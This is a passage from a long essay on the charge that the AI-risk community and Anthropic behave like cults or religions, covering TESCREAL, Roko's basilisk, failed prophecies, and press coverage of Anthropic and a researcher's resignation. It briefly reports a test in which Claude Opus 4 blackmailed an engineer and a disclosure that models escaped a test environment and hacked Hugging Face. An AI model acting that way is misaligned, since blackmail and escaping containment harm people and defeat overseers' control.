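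The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, extends the comparison in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). In Torres's account, twentieth-century atheists who missed the hope that religion gives invented a secular replacement. They replaced heaven with a future that people build for themselves, and resurrection with cryonics, in which a company freezes the dead in the hope that later technology will revive them. AGI took the place of God, or of a demon if it turned against its makers.

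Beth Singler's 2018 article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines the LessWrong post by a user called Roko that Yudkowsky deleted in 2010. Roko reasoned that a well-meaning superintelligence would do more good if people built it sooner, so it might threaten anyone who knew about it and failed to help. A reader who accepts this has a reason to devote their life to building the machine, and can no longer claim ignorance. Singler compares the story with Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and believing requires giving up little. She treats the story as a case of "implicit religion", a scholarly term for religious patterns in places people consider secular.

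The basilisk shares the best-known flaw of Pascal's wager. Pascal's critics argued that a different god might reward unbelievers, and a different machine could equally punish the people who helped to build it. Without a reason to think one machine is more likely than the other, the threats cancel out.

Some of these similarities to religion are only verbal. "God-like AI" and Elon Musk's remark that AI developers are "summoning the demon" are vivid images for a very capable machine. Replacing them with "AI far more capable than people" would leave every argument about the machine unchanged. Calling Yudkowsky a prophet or his essays scripture is no better evidence of a religion, since people also call a cookbook the bible of French cooking.

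Other similarities are structural, meaning the belief itself would change without them. Members of the AI-risk community and singularitarians both expect one event to divide history in two. Many think a small number of people alive today can affect how it turns out, which gives ordinary work enormous meaning. People also use this expectation to decide how to live, including which career to choose and where to give their money. These features help explain the devotion and anxiety that earlier studies of converts describe.

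Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil well, but it fits Yudkowsky less well. Ancient apocalypses promised the faithful that their side would win, and Kurzweil offers a similar assurance, while Yudkowsky thinks people will probably lose. Most members of the AI-risk community also attach a probability to the catastrophe, try to prevent it and would be delighted to be wrong, whereas religious believers rarely try to prevent the Second Coming.

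Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives a simpler reply to Torres. Atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. If working together for a better world were enough to make a group a religion, trade unions and environmental groups would be religions too. This is a good answer to anyone who uses "religion" as an insult, but a weaker one to Geraci, who means no insult and whose comparison depends on the particular structure of the story.

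### The TESCREAL thesis

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, around 1990, and modern cosmists want people to merge with machines and spread through the universe. Torres coined the acronym while writing a 2024 *First Monday* paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They wanted to know why companies treat AGI as an obvious goal. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument.

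1. The seven ideologies form one bundle, because each grew out of earlier ones and many people belong to several.
2. The bundle descends from eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers tried to improve "human stock" by controlling who had children. Leading eugenicists then developed transhumanism, among them Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. From the 1990s a second wave hoped that genetic engineering could improve people within a single generation.
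3. The prejudices of the first eugenicists survive in the bundle, above all in a preoccupation with IQ.
4. Its believers expect AGI to bring either utopia or extinction, so they think nothing matters more than building it safely.
5. Some believers are extremely rich, and their money and influence drive the race to build AGI.
6. The race does harm now. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test it properly for safety. Developing it consumes huge resources, and talk of future dangers helps companies avoid responsibility for present ones.

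Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes instead.

The historical links between the movements are the best-supported part of this argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the extropian movement and later shaped the AI-risk community. The claim that the ideologies drive the AGI race fits the early years better than the present. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, later co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. But Truthdig concedes that Microsoft and Google want profits, and a company that expects AGI to be profitable has reason to build it regardless of any theory about trillions of future people.

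Critics object that citing the link to eugenics condemns an idea for its origins. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which people still use despite his views on breeding. An idea's origins also don't show that people who hold it today share its founders' motives.

Gebru and Torres's answer is that the discriminatory attitudes themselves persist. Their evidence includes an email that Bostrom sent to the extropian mailing list, claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. When Torres found it, Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur but, according to Truthdig, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Truthdig also cites a former effective altruist's report that leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120. Such cases are serious evidence about the people involved, but they cannot show how common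 these attitudes are among the many thousands who read LessWrong or give to effective charities. Finding that out would require a survey that asked members and similar non-members the same questions.

Other critics object that Torres lumps together people who oppose one another. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on the most advanced AI, and Marc Andreessen thinks slowing AI down will kill people. Torres replies that people on both sides of such disputes share one worldview. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists' and accelerationists' visions of the future "are more or less identical".

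Brennan partly agrees. A medieval peasant who met American Democrats and Republicans would be struck by what they share, such as a belief in elections and free speech, and would need a name for it. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent descendants of humanity should spread among the stars. Outsiders who don't know this will struggle to follow their disagreement.

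Brennan complains that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. Truthdig defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies. By that definition, a LessWrong reader who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets qualifies, even if she thinks AGI is a fantasy and doesn't want to live forever. David Wood, a transhumanist, writes in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that longtermism doesn't guide his decisions and that he wants technology to improve the lives of people living today. Brennan spends much of the rest of the reply attacking Torres's hopes for a society without economic growth, which are irrelevant to whether the TESCREAL bundle exists.

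The paper's claim about testing doesn't depend on the history. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The makers of a general-purpose AI cannot list everything that people will do with it, whereas a bridge engineer knows what load to test for. "Cannot" is a little too strong, since evaluators do test models for particular dangerous abilities. But many safety researchers would accept that nobody can yet certify such a system as safe, and Yudkowsky would put this more strongly than Gebru does.

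### When a prophecy fails

People who compare the AI-risk community to a cult often add that its members would keep believing even if their predictions failed. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue the believers by flying saucer. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group had shunned publicity before that night and then began to recruit eagerly. The psychologists attributed this change to cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one another or with the facts. They argued that winning converts would ease the discomfort by making the belief seem more plausible.

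*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) disputes nearly all of this, using the researchers' notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the date. They sent out copies of her messages, planned a book and lectured visiting teenagers. The psychologists wrote that no publisher had printed the group's announcement of August 1954, but a magazine printed it in September. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. They treated the hour or more Martin spent explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December as part of a quiet period, but took the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, after a first promised rescue had failed, as a sign of new zeal.

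The notes also show that Riecken interfered. Members called him "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual rank, which he encouraged. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the famous message that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood. Afterwards, Kelly writes, Martin recanted and the group dissolved.

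A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suspected that Kelly was overstating the contrast, but the commenter had read neither the book nor the archive. The original account holds up on one point, that the group turned down most reporters before the flood date and sought them out afterwards. But because a researcher was acting as a spiritual authority, nobody can tell what the believers would have done on their own.

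Studies of other groups support Kelly's wider point. Researchers who followed Pentecostals and a Baha'i group through failed predictions did not find the surge in recruitment that Festinger expected, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment suffered. Scholars who say that movements usually survive failed predictions have mostly studied movements that still exist, since disbanded ones leave few people to interview. J. Gordon Melton's influential review relied on five groups as examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of them broke up at once, one lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

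It is harder to say what would count as a failed prophecy about AI. Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but no group had gathered to wait for it. Most people in the AI-risk community give probabilities, and how much a single outcome counts against a forecast depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035, and another gives 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the second person had given that outcome a probability of 95% and the first only 10%, so the evidence favours the second by 9.5 to 1. It would favour the second person by only about 1.06 to 1 over someone who had given a 10% chance of catastrophe.

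Many warnings are also conditional. The claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone could be directly disproved only if a company built one that way and people survived. Until then, outsiders can test smaller predictions that support the warning, such as that more capable systems will more often resist correction or deceive their testers.

Barker describes several ways believers deal with a missed date, and two are easy to imagine in AI communities. Believers may recalculate the date, as the American preacher William Miller did in 1844. Forecasters also change their dates for AGI, and are right to do so when the evidence changes. The change looks more like an excuse when the new date is always a few years away and the forecaster never said what would count as a mistake. Believers may also say that their own efforts prevented the disaster, as Martin did. Safety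 researchers could one day say the same, and they might be right, because precautions sometimes work. To support the claim, they would need to identify a specific failure and the safeguard that prevented it.

Sceptics also make predictions, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed some of them in a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2022 language models still failed at problems like adding one trophy to two others, and by Alexander's account Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum a year later. Alexander picked the examples himself, but they are fair, and people who ask the AI-risk community to name its failed predictions should expect to be asked for their own. Forecasts since early 2025 have mostly erred by expecting too little of AI, so the AI-risk community has less failure to explain away than Martin's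 followers had.

### How members answer the charge

Members have usually answered the cult charge with evidence. One rationalist, replying to a critical newspaper article, took the first list of warning signs that came up in a web search and went through all ten. The community has no central leadership that could demand obedience, and members openly disagree with Yudkowsky. Writing a good criticism of a well-known rationalist is a quick way to gain status. People who leave often call themselves "post-rationalists" and keep their friends. Effective altruists have held a contest with prizes for the best criticism of their movement. The writer accepted only one of the ten signs, that followers never feel "good enough", and admitted to feeling this too.

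Some readers on LessWrong were not persuaded. One pointed out that Mormons don't see their church as a cult from the inside either, so this kind of defence "proves too much". Another had grown up in a religion that taught its evangelists to listen patiently to other people's doubts while having none themselves. A group can welcome criticism without ever acting on it. Several members preferred to say that rationalism is not a cult but has produced some.

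When members deny that their group is a cult, critics can treat the denial as further evidence that it is one. Used this way, the accusation is a bad one, because no answer could weaken it. But the critics are right that members' sincerity is weak evidence, since people who are content with a group mostly stay and write its defences, while those it has hurt are more likely to have left. Barker finds the opposite bias among campaigners against cults, who collect the bad facts about a movement and ignore the ordinary ones.

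Outsiders can avoid both biases by checking things that don't depend on anyone's loyalty, such as whether people who leave keep their jobs, homes and friends, whether someone independent handles complaints, and whether organisations publish their accounts. GiveWell, for example, publishes its records and a list of its mistakes, which is better evidence of openness than an essay. These checks work for an organisation with staff and a budget, but they work badly for a loose community with no membership list, where nobody has the authority to expel an abuser and anybody can say afterwards that the abuser never belonged.

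Barker also advises people to distinguish between a movement, its leaders and its ordinary members. Much of the argument about rationalists mixes these up, since defenders describe typical members while critics describe the worst leaders of the smallest groups.

### What a verdict would show about AI risk

If sociologists agreed that the rationalist community was a high-demand group that put improper pressure on its members, parents and university officials would have good reason to act on the finding. Donors could insist on separating people's housing from their jobs. Governments could give less weight to claims that rest only on members' word, including appeals to infohazards.

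Deciding whether these communities are cults or religions would not show whether a superintelligent machine would share human goals. If outsiders can repeat an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, the result does not depend on who runs it.

Deciding that these communities are not cults would do just as little to support the warnings. Friendly, open and well-run groups are often wrong, and so are respected scholars. If Kelly is right, Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, who belonged to no cult, misled psychologists and historians of religion for nearly seventy years, and the evidence for this came from their own notes.

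## How journalists and political critics use the cult comparison

Journalists who liken an AI community to a cult rarely apply Lifton's criteria or a sociologist's definition. They usually build the comparison from details such as a former insider's striking phrase, an odd ritual or household, a founder whom members revere, a link to companies that affect everyone, and sometimes a follower who turned violent. Even if each detail is accurate, together they may not support the comparison.

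### The parts of the story

In February 2021 the New York Times published an article about Slate Star Codex, the blog that Scott Alexander wrote before Astral Codex Ten. He had taken the blog down the previous summer because the reporter planned to print his real surname. The article described group houses and polyamory, quoted a computer scientist who compared rationalists to hippies, and connected the blog's readers to OpenAI, DeepMind and the investor Peter Thiel. In place of the violent follower who appears in some cult comparisons, it had far-right commenters on the blog. It also stated that Alexander had aligned himself with the political scientist Charles Murray, whom it identified by his claims about race and IQ. The post behind that statement agreed with Murray about poverty, so it was poor evidence of Alexander's opinions on race.

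Two articles from early 2023 made better use of similar details than the New York Times article, where shared houses and overlapping relationships mainly showed that rationalists were unusual. TIME interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them, and seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment to assault. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek reported on mental breakdowns and alleged sexual abuse in the Bay Area's rationalist circles. Shared houses and overlapping relationships were relevant to both stories because a woman whose friends, landlord and employer all know one another risks a great deal by complaining.

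To Vima, in a story from the Wall Street Journal, describes a group house where Dario Amodei lived with Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In early 2016 the two men debated the right way to build AI there with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which made its large grant to OpenAI the following year, when Amodei was working for OpenAI. Anyone judging that grant needs to know about the living arrangement, which Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

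The killings linked to the Zizians have since given writers such as Abrams a violent example. Omni's *Amodeis ”sekt”*, a Swedish explainer from November 2026, makes the link to powerful companies most clearly. It discusses how a few eccentric doomsday prophets in Silicon Valley came to influence some of the world's most powerful AI companies.

### The Washington Post's report on Anthropic

Omni was following up a Washington Post report by Nitasha Tiku, published within days of Anthropic's record stock market flotation. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces long extracts from it. Tiku interviewed over a dozen people who knew the company's culture, some of them current or former employees. Several asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. She also used court records, an archived careers page and a screenshot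 of a text message.

Anthropic has most of the features that usually prompt the cult comparison. Employees call themselves "Ants". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, addresses them through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". According to the Post, people inside the company treat several of his beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that Claude might be conscious. An employee who left in 2026 described a widespread feeling that Anthropic was so responsible that "it's responsible to acquire more power".

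The best-documented finding is a 2022 memo in which Amodei told staff he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. The memo comes from court records, so it does not depend on an anonymous source's memory. It also makes his public warnings harder to dismiss as publicity, because he was giving similar ones privately before Anthropic had a chatbot on the market.

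Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the report, cites two named critics. Arpit Gupta, an economist at New York University, attended a two-day programme at Anthropic and left feeling that his hosts disliked the public debate about AI and wanted to change it. Geoffrey Irving, a former colleague of Amodei's, thinks Anthropic is becoming more like other AI companies as it gets drawn into the race. His criticism doesn't fit the cult comparison well, because he fears that commercial pressure is weakening the founders' convictions.

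The cult remark came from an Anthropic hiring manager, who texted an unsuccessful candidate that the company's culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The Post saw a screenshot, so there is little doubt about the words, and they are more telling from a manager than they would be from someone the company had rejected. It is less clear what the manager meant. The manager may have been warning the candidate, consoling them or making the sort of joke that gave the Vision Quests their name. If it was a joke, it should not be read as a report that anyone was controlled, although people in controlling groups make jokes too.

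A former employee made a more serious allegation, that Anthropic had investigated who leaked Amodei's views on funding from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified. Many companies with no grand mission also dismiss people for leaking, but at an AI company, fear of dismissal could also stop someone from reporting a safety problem. Znews writes that Anthropic declined to comment, but doesn't make clear whether this refers to the leak inquiry or the whole report.

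Amodei told Fortune that he speaks candidly at the Vision Quests, that he at first resisted the name, and that employees have "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". According to Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*, Anthropic claims a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in its flotation documents, though a company trying to attract investors would be expected to describe itself favourably.

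Other outlets were less careful when they retold the report. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily ran *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), whose title refers to shocking inside information about a corporate culture "like an evil cult". The Chinese government also uses the title's word for "evil cult", *xiejiao*, for banned groups.

| Outlet | Who compared what to a cult |
|---|---|
| Slashdot, quoting the Post | A hiring manager, about an interview |
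| Znews | First a candidate, about joining the company; further down, a recruiter, about the interview |
| Sing Tao Daily | Nobody named in the headline; the whole corporate culture |
| Omni | The Post, about the whole corporate culture |

Znews also described the dozen or more people familiar with the company as a dozen or more current and former employees. Someone who read only the retellings would think that more insiders had made a stronger claim.

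### What the culture interviews test

Anthropic has never hidden its culture interview, which its president, Daniela Amodei, has said dates from "day one". Accounts of one question differ. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) quoted an applicant who recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee explained that interviewers get suggested questions rather than a fixed script.

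Two former employees told Axios that this question was "not previously" part of the process. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that candidates were getting it by 2025. Both can be true if Anthropic added the question after the two had left or stopped interviewing. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s ‘Mission Vs Profit’ Test* omitted "previously" and reported that the two disputed that the question is part of the process at all. Nine days before the Axios report, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote in *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026) that TIME had already published a version of the question. The title asks whether Amodei is a chief executive or a cult leader.

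Anthropic has a sensible reason to ask, because a company that says it might stop selling a dangerous product needs employees who would accept the loss. Most of its employees own shares. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that by late 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees, nearly all of them millionaires after it went public. They have far more to lose from a pause than the staff did in 2022.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic's interview selects people who agree with Amodei. The Information found that the interview carries more weight and focuses more on ethics than its equivalent at other AI companies. A recruiter told one engineer that few applicants get through it unscathed, and for many candidates, recruiters also question former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character. One candidate had to read Amodei's essays beforehand. Znews concludes that Anthropic chooses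 people for their absolute agreement with his vision, but a candidate can read an essay and argue with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, drawing on Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company itself.

One writer on Blind admitted to an interviewer that they would not be happy if the shares fell to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Other candidates now pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. As the questions become better known, interviewers will find it harder to tell candidates who believe in the mission from those who have rehearsed.

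### Whether employees argue with Amodei

Employees' freedom to disagree is better evidence about Anthropic's culture than any nickname. 机器之心 describes personal "notebooks" on Slack, the company's messaging system, where employees post their ideas and worries for colleagues to read. According to Znews, Amodei encourages discussion at the Vision Quests, but some outsiders who had talked with Anthropic's staff noticed them often repeating his positions. Even if employees argue freely about products or strategy, it is possible that none of them question whether the company should be building such powerful AI.

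In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026), a former employee, recalls telling a co-founder during his recruitment that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder said this was wrong, and that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was the moment he decided to join. So disagreeing with a founder did not cost him the job, and the founder's air of inside knowledge won him over. Vendrov warns that he is recalling a few months in a junior role in 2022 and 2023, that he wrote little down, and that he remembers the emotional moments best.

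None of this settles the question. It would help to know whether staff objections have ever changed a major decision, and what happened to the people who raised them.

### Other descriptions of the same devotion

Reporters have seen the same commitment and described it differently. In NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), the journalist Kevin Roose read from notes he took at Anthropic in 2023, when it had about 150 employees in a cramped office. He had found "nothing fake or cynical" in the employees' anxiety and called Anthropic the most worried company he had covered. He also doubted that anyone should invest in it. His co-host, Casey Newton, disclosed that his own fiancé works for Anthropic.

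In her early 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety*, Parmy Olson treats the cult as a business advantage. She calls Amodei the "high priest" and reports that people close to the company describe a cult-like atmosphere. She argues that shared purpose spares Anthropic the internal friction that slows Google and Microsoft, and notes that about 2,000 employees launched more than 30 products and features in January. The column also cites the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who gives part of the credit to Anthropic's focus on one very good coding tool while OpenAI pursued several markets at once.

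At the other extreme, *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (Tech Times UK, 2026) is based on reports that its own summary describes as unverified. Znews repeated the rumour in a photo caption two months later.

Reporting on how Anthropic's leaders think about Claude is much firmer. The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a New York Times story, describes the company's private meetings with dozens of scholars from several faiths. Rabbi Mois Navon, a former computer engineer, realised over dinner that the co-founder Christopher Olah and his colleagues were treating Claude as "a conscious being". Closed groups do not usually invite experts from rival traditions to advise them on morality. But Anthropic had many of the scholars sign nondisclosure agreements, which limits what they can tell others.

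### Critics with opposite policies

David Sacks, while advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of fearmongering to influence regulators, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. StationLM's *Can Anthropic Control What It's Building?*, a machine-written podcast summary, reports that he called the company part of a "Doomer cult". Sacks wants lighter regulation of AI, especially fewer state laws.

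Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, makes a similar case in the right-wing outlet The Blaze. He opposes Anthropic's campaign to limit exports of advanced chips to China and defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of his charges concern conduct that readers can check, such as the company's hiring of former Biden officials and its $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books, while others are based on funding ties. He also cites a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, and he considers this hypocritical for a company that warns of doom. The result also supports the warning, since Anthropic fears that AI systems will behave this way.

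Public, another outlet hostile to Anthropic, says the company's founders hold an "apocalyptic Malthusian ideology" like the one it sees behind climate policy. Part of its evidence is that Amodei took the title of an essay from a 1967 poem about nature and computers.

Critics on the left say similar things about the same people. Bucar (2026) argues in the TIME article *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that technology leaders' "eschatology", their beliefs about how history ends, shapes AI behind closed doors. Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the industry's leaders hold everyone "hostage" by insisting that nobody can stop AI. He added that people are still free to reject this ideology. The technology critic Jeff Jarvis has adopted Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL label but is wary of laws that grow out of moral panics.

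These critics want conflicting policies. Sacks and Wilcox object to Anthropic because they think its fears will slow American AI down, while Gebru and Torres object to the AI race itself. If Anthropic's leaders do hold a quasi-religious belief, that alone supports neither position. The critics need other arguments, about jobs, competition, China or present harms, to justify the policies they want.

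Competitors use the comparison too, including Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. After the story about the religious scholars, he wrote that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models and called it a safety issue, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic*. His concern is reasonable, because users who treat a chatbot as sacred may stop questioning it.

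Amodei has himself used the comparison against people more worried than he is. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned against "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called this an "associative attack" that lowers the status of the more worried and protects Amodei from the same charge. Mowshowitz is right about the word "quasi-religious". But Amodei also complained that some of these people had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and they can answer that complaint by producing the evidence.

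### What studies of news coverage have measured

The articles discussed here cannot show how common the cult comparison is, because they stand out for using it. Content analysis can measure this. Researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, then have readers or software sort them into categories.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI as optimistic or pessimistic and to mark particular hopes and fears. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but the fear of losing control of AI became more common in the later years. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues coded 399 articles that five American newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. The articles mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks but tended to describe the risks more specifically.

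Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets, published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. If reporters had long been repeating companies' claims about AI, their later investigations of those companies were overdue.

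None of the three studies measured how often journalists compare people who warn about AI to a cult, and all of them predate ChatGPT. Measuring this would require collecting every article about certain organisations from a fixed list of outlets. Coders could record each use of words like "cult" and "prophet", who said them, and whether the article also explained the argument for AI risk. The study would also need a comparison group, because journalists have been writing about the "cult" of Apple for decades. A high count for Anthropic would mean little if reporters described every company with devoted employees the same way.

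### Scrutiny and dismissal

Reporters have good reasons to investigate Anthropic's culture. Amodei often tells his staff that AI companies will have the power of nation-states. The company asks governments and customers to trust its judgement, but outsiders cannot observe most of its decisions. If employees' convictions are supposed to restrain the company when safety conflicts with profit, the public has an interest in knowing how it selects those employees and what happens to the ones who object.

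Access affects what reporters can find. Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker, whom Fresh Air (2026) interviewed, spent months inside Anthropic. He had time to observe ordinary work, but he needed the company's cooperation. Tiku's anonymous sources could speak without the company's permission, but readers cannot judge their motives.

The philosopher Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, suggests asking anyone who forecasts disaster whether they have a conflict of interest, whether their "very peculiar social context" might blind them, and what data support the prediction. She thinks the answers often weaken a forecast quickly. This is good advice when an executive whose company is about to sell shares gives a number without evidence. The questions about interests and social context help a reader judge how far to trust the speaker's word. If the speaker also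 offers evidence, the question about data matters most, and the speaker's social context has no bearing on the answer.

One way to check a critical article is to take out the word "cult" and everything that is merely odd, and see what remains. This removes the nickname "Ants" and the poem, but leaves the dismissal over the leak, the scholars' nondisclosure agreements and the way the company chooses its staff. Each of these would deserve attention even at a company with no beliefs about the end of the world.

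In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, listed nine actions Anthropic had taken over the previous year that he thought undermined its commitments. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a new safety policy that dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei replied at length with counterexamples, such as delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos and supporting export controls that his competitors disliked. Mowshowitz accepted that several of these were substantial sacrifices for Anthropic, but still thought the company's safety culture was inadequate.

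## How insiders' warnings reach a mass audience

Reporters who investigate AI companies depend on insiders, but insiders can also address the public directly. In 2023 they did so mainly through open letters. A March letter called for a pause in AI development, but no leading lab announced one. In May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both did.

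In 2024 Salla Westerstrand and colleagues examined such warnings as speech acts (things people do by speaking). They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker implicitly claims that the statement is true, that the speaker sincerely believes it, and that it is legitimate for the speaker to make it. Well-known signatories can help support the claims to sincerity and legitimacy, but they do less to support the claim to truth, because a 22-word statement has no room for an argument.

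A single insider can reach far more people than a letter if the warning spreads in stages. Someone who has worked at a leading company writes a short message in advance. Well-connected friends share it within minutes, so reporters and strangers see it. Colleagues confirm it, so readers no longer depend on one person's word. The press then reports it, and politicians respond. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 went through all these stages in about two days.

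### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, images and code before anyone teaches it how to behave. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he posted a seven-message thread on X on the evening of 8 September, San Francisco time. Some European reports give the date as 9 September because it was already morning there.

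In his first message, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. He then wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives speak carefully to the press but voice their fears in private. In the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he tried to explain why such people keep working. He wrote that many at OpenAI have not really taken in the risk, while people at Anthropic understand it but want to reach superintelligence first because they expect everyone else to behave irresponsibly. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to limit their pace, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

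In a TIME interview, reprinted by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon gave two reasons for leaving: AI was speeding up, and nobody had it under control. As an example of the speed, he pointed to OpenAI's recent announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, after about 10,000 of its agents had worked on it for 88 hours. As an example of the lack of control, he pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

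The thread contained no documents, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for offering no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*. These objections are weaker against Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe than against his claim that they are right. Three years at two labs qualify him to report their belief, but not to settle whether it is true. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private.

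Reports disagree about how long he worked at Anthropic. He told Mills he had been there four months, and that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares. TechSpot says he arrived in July, and Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) says he stayed less than two months. By all of these accounts, he left too early to keep Anthropic shares. He still has shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments stopped the race.

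### The first two hours

Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread and revised it several times with a friend, Kleine Zeitung reports. He hoped it would go "a bit viral". He had opened his X account only in January and had few followers, so he needed other people to spread the thread. He says he asked about ten.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shared the warning with his 50,000 followers after ten minutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network also shared it within 15 minutes. The Wall Street Journal published an article within a few hours, which suggests that its reporters knew in advance.

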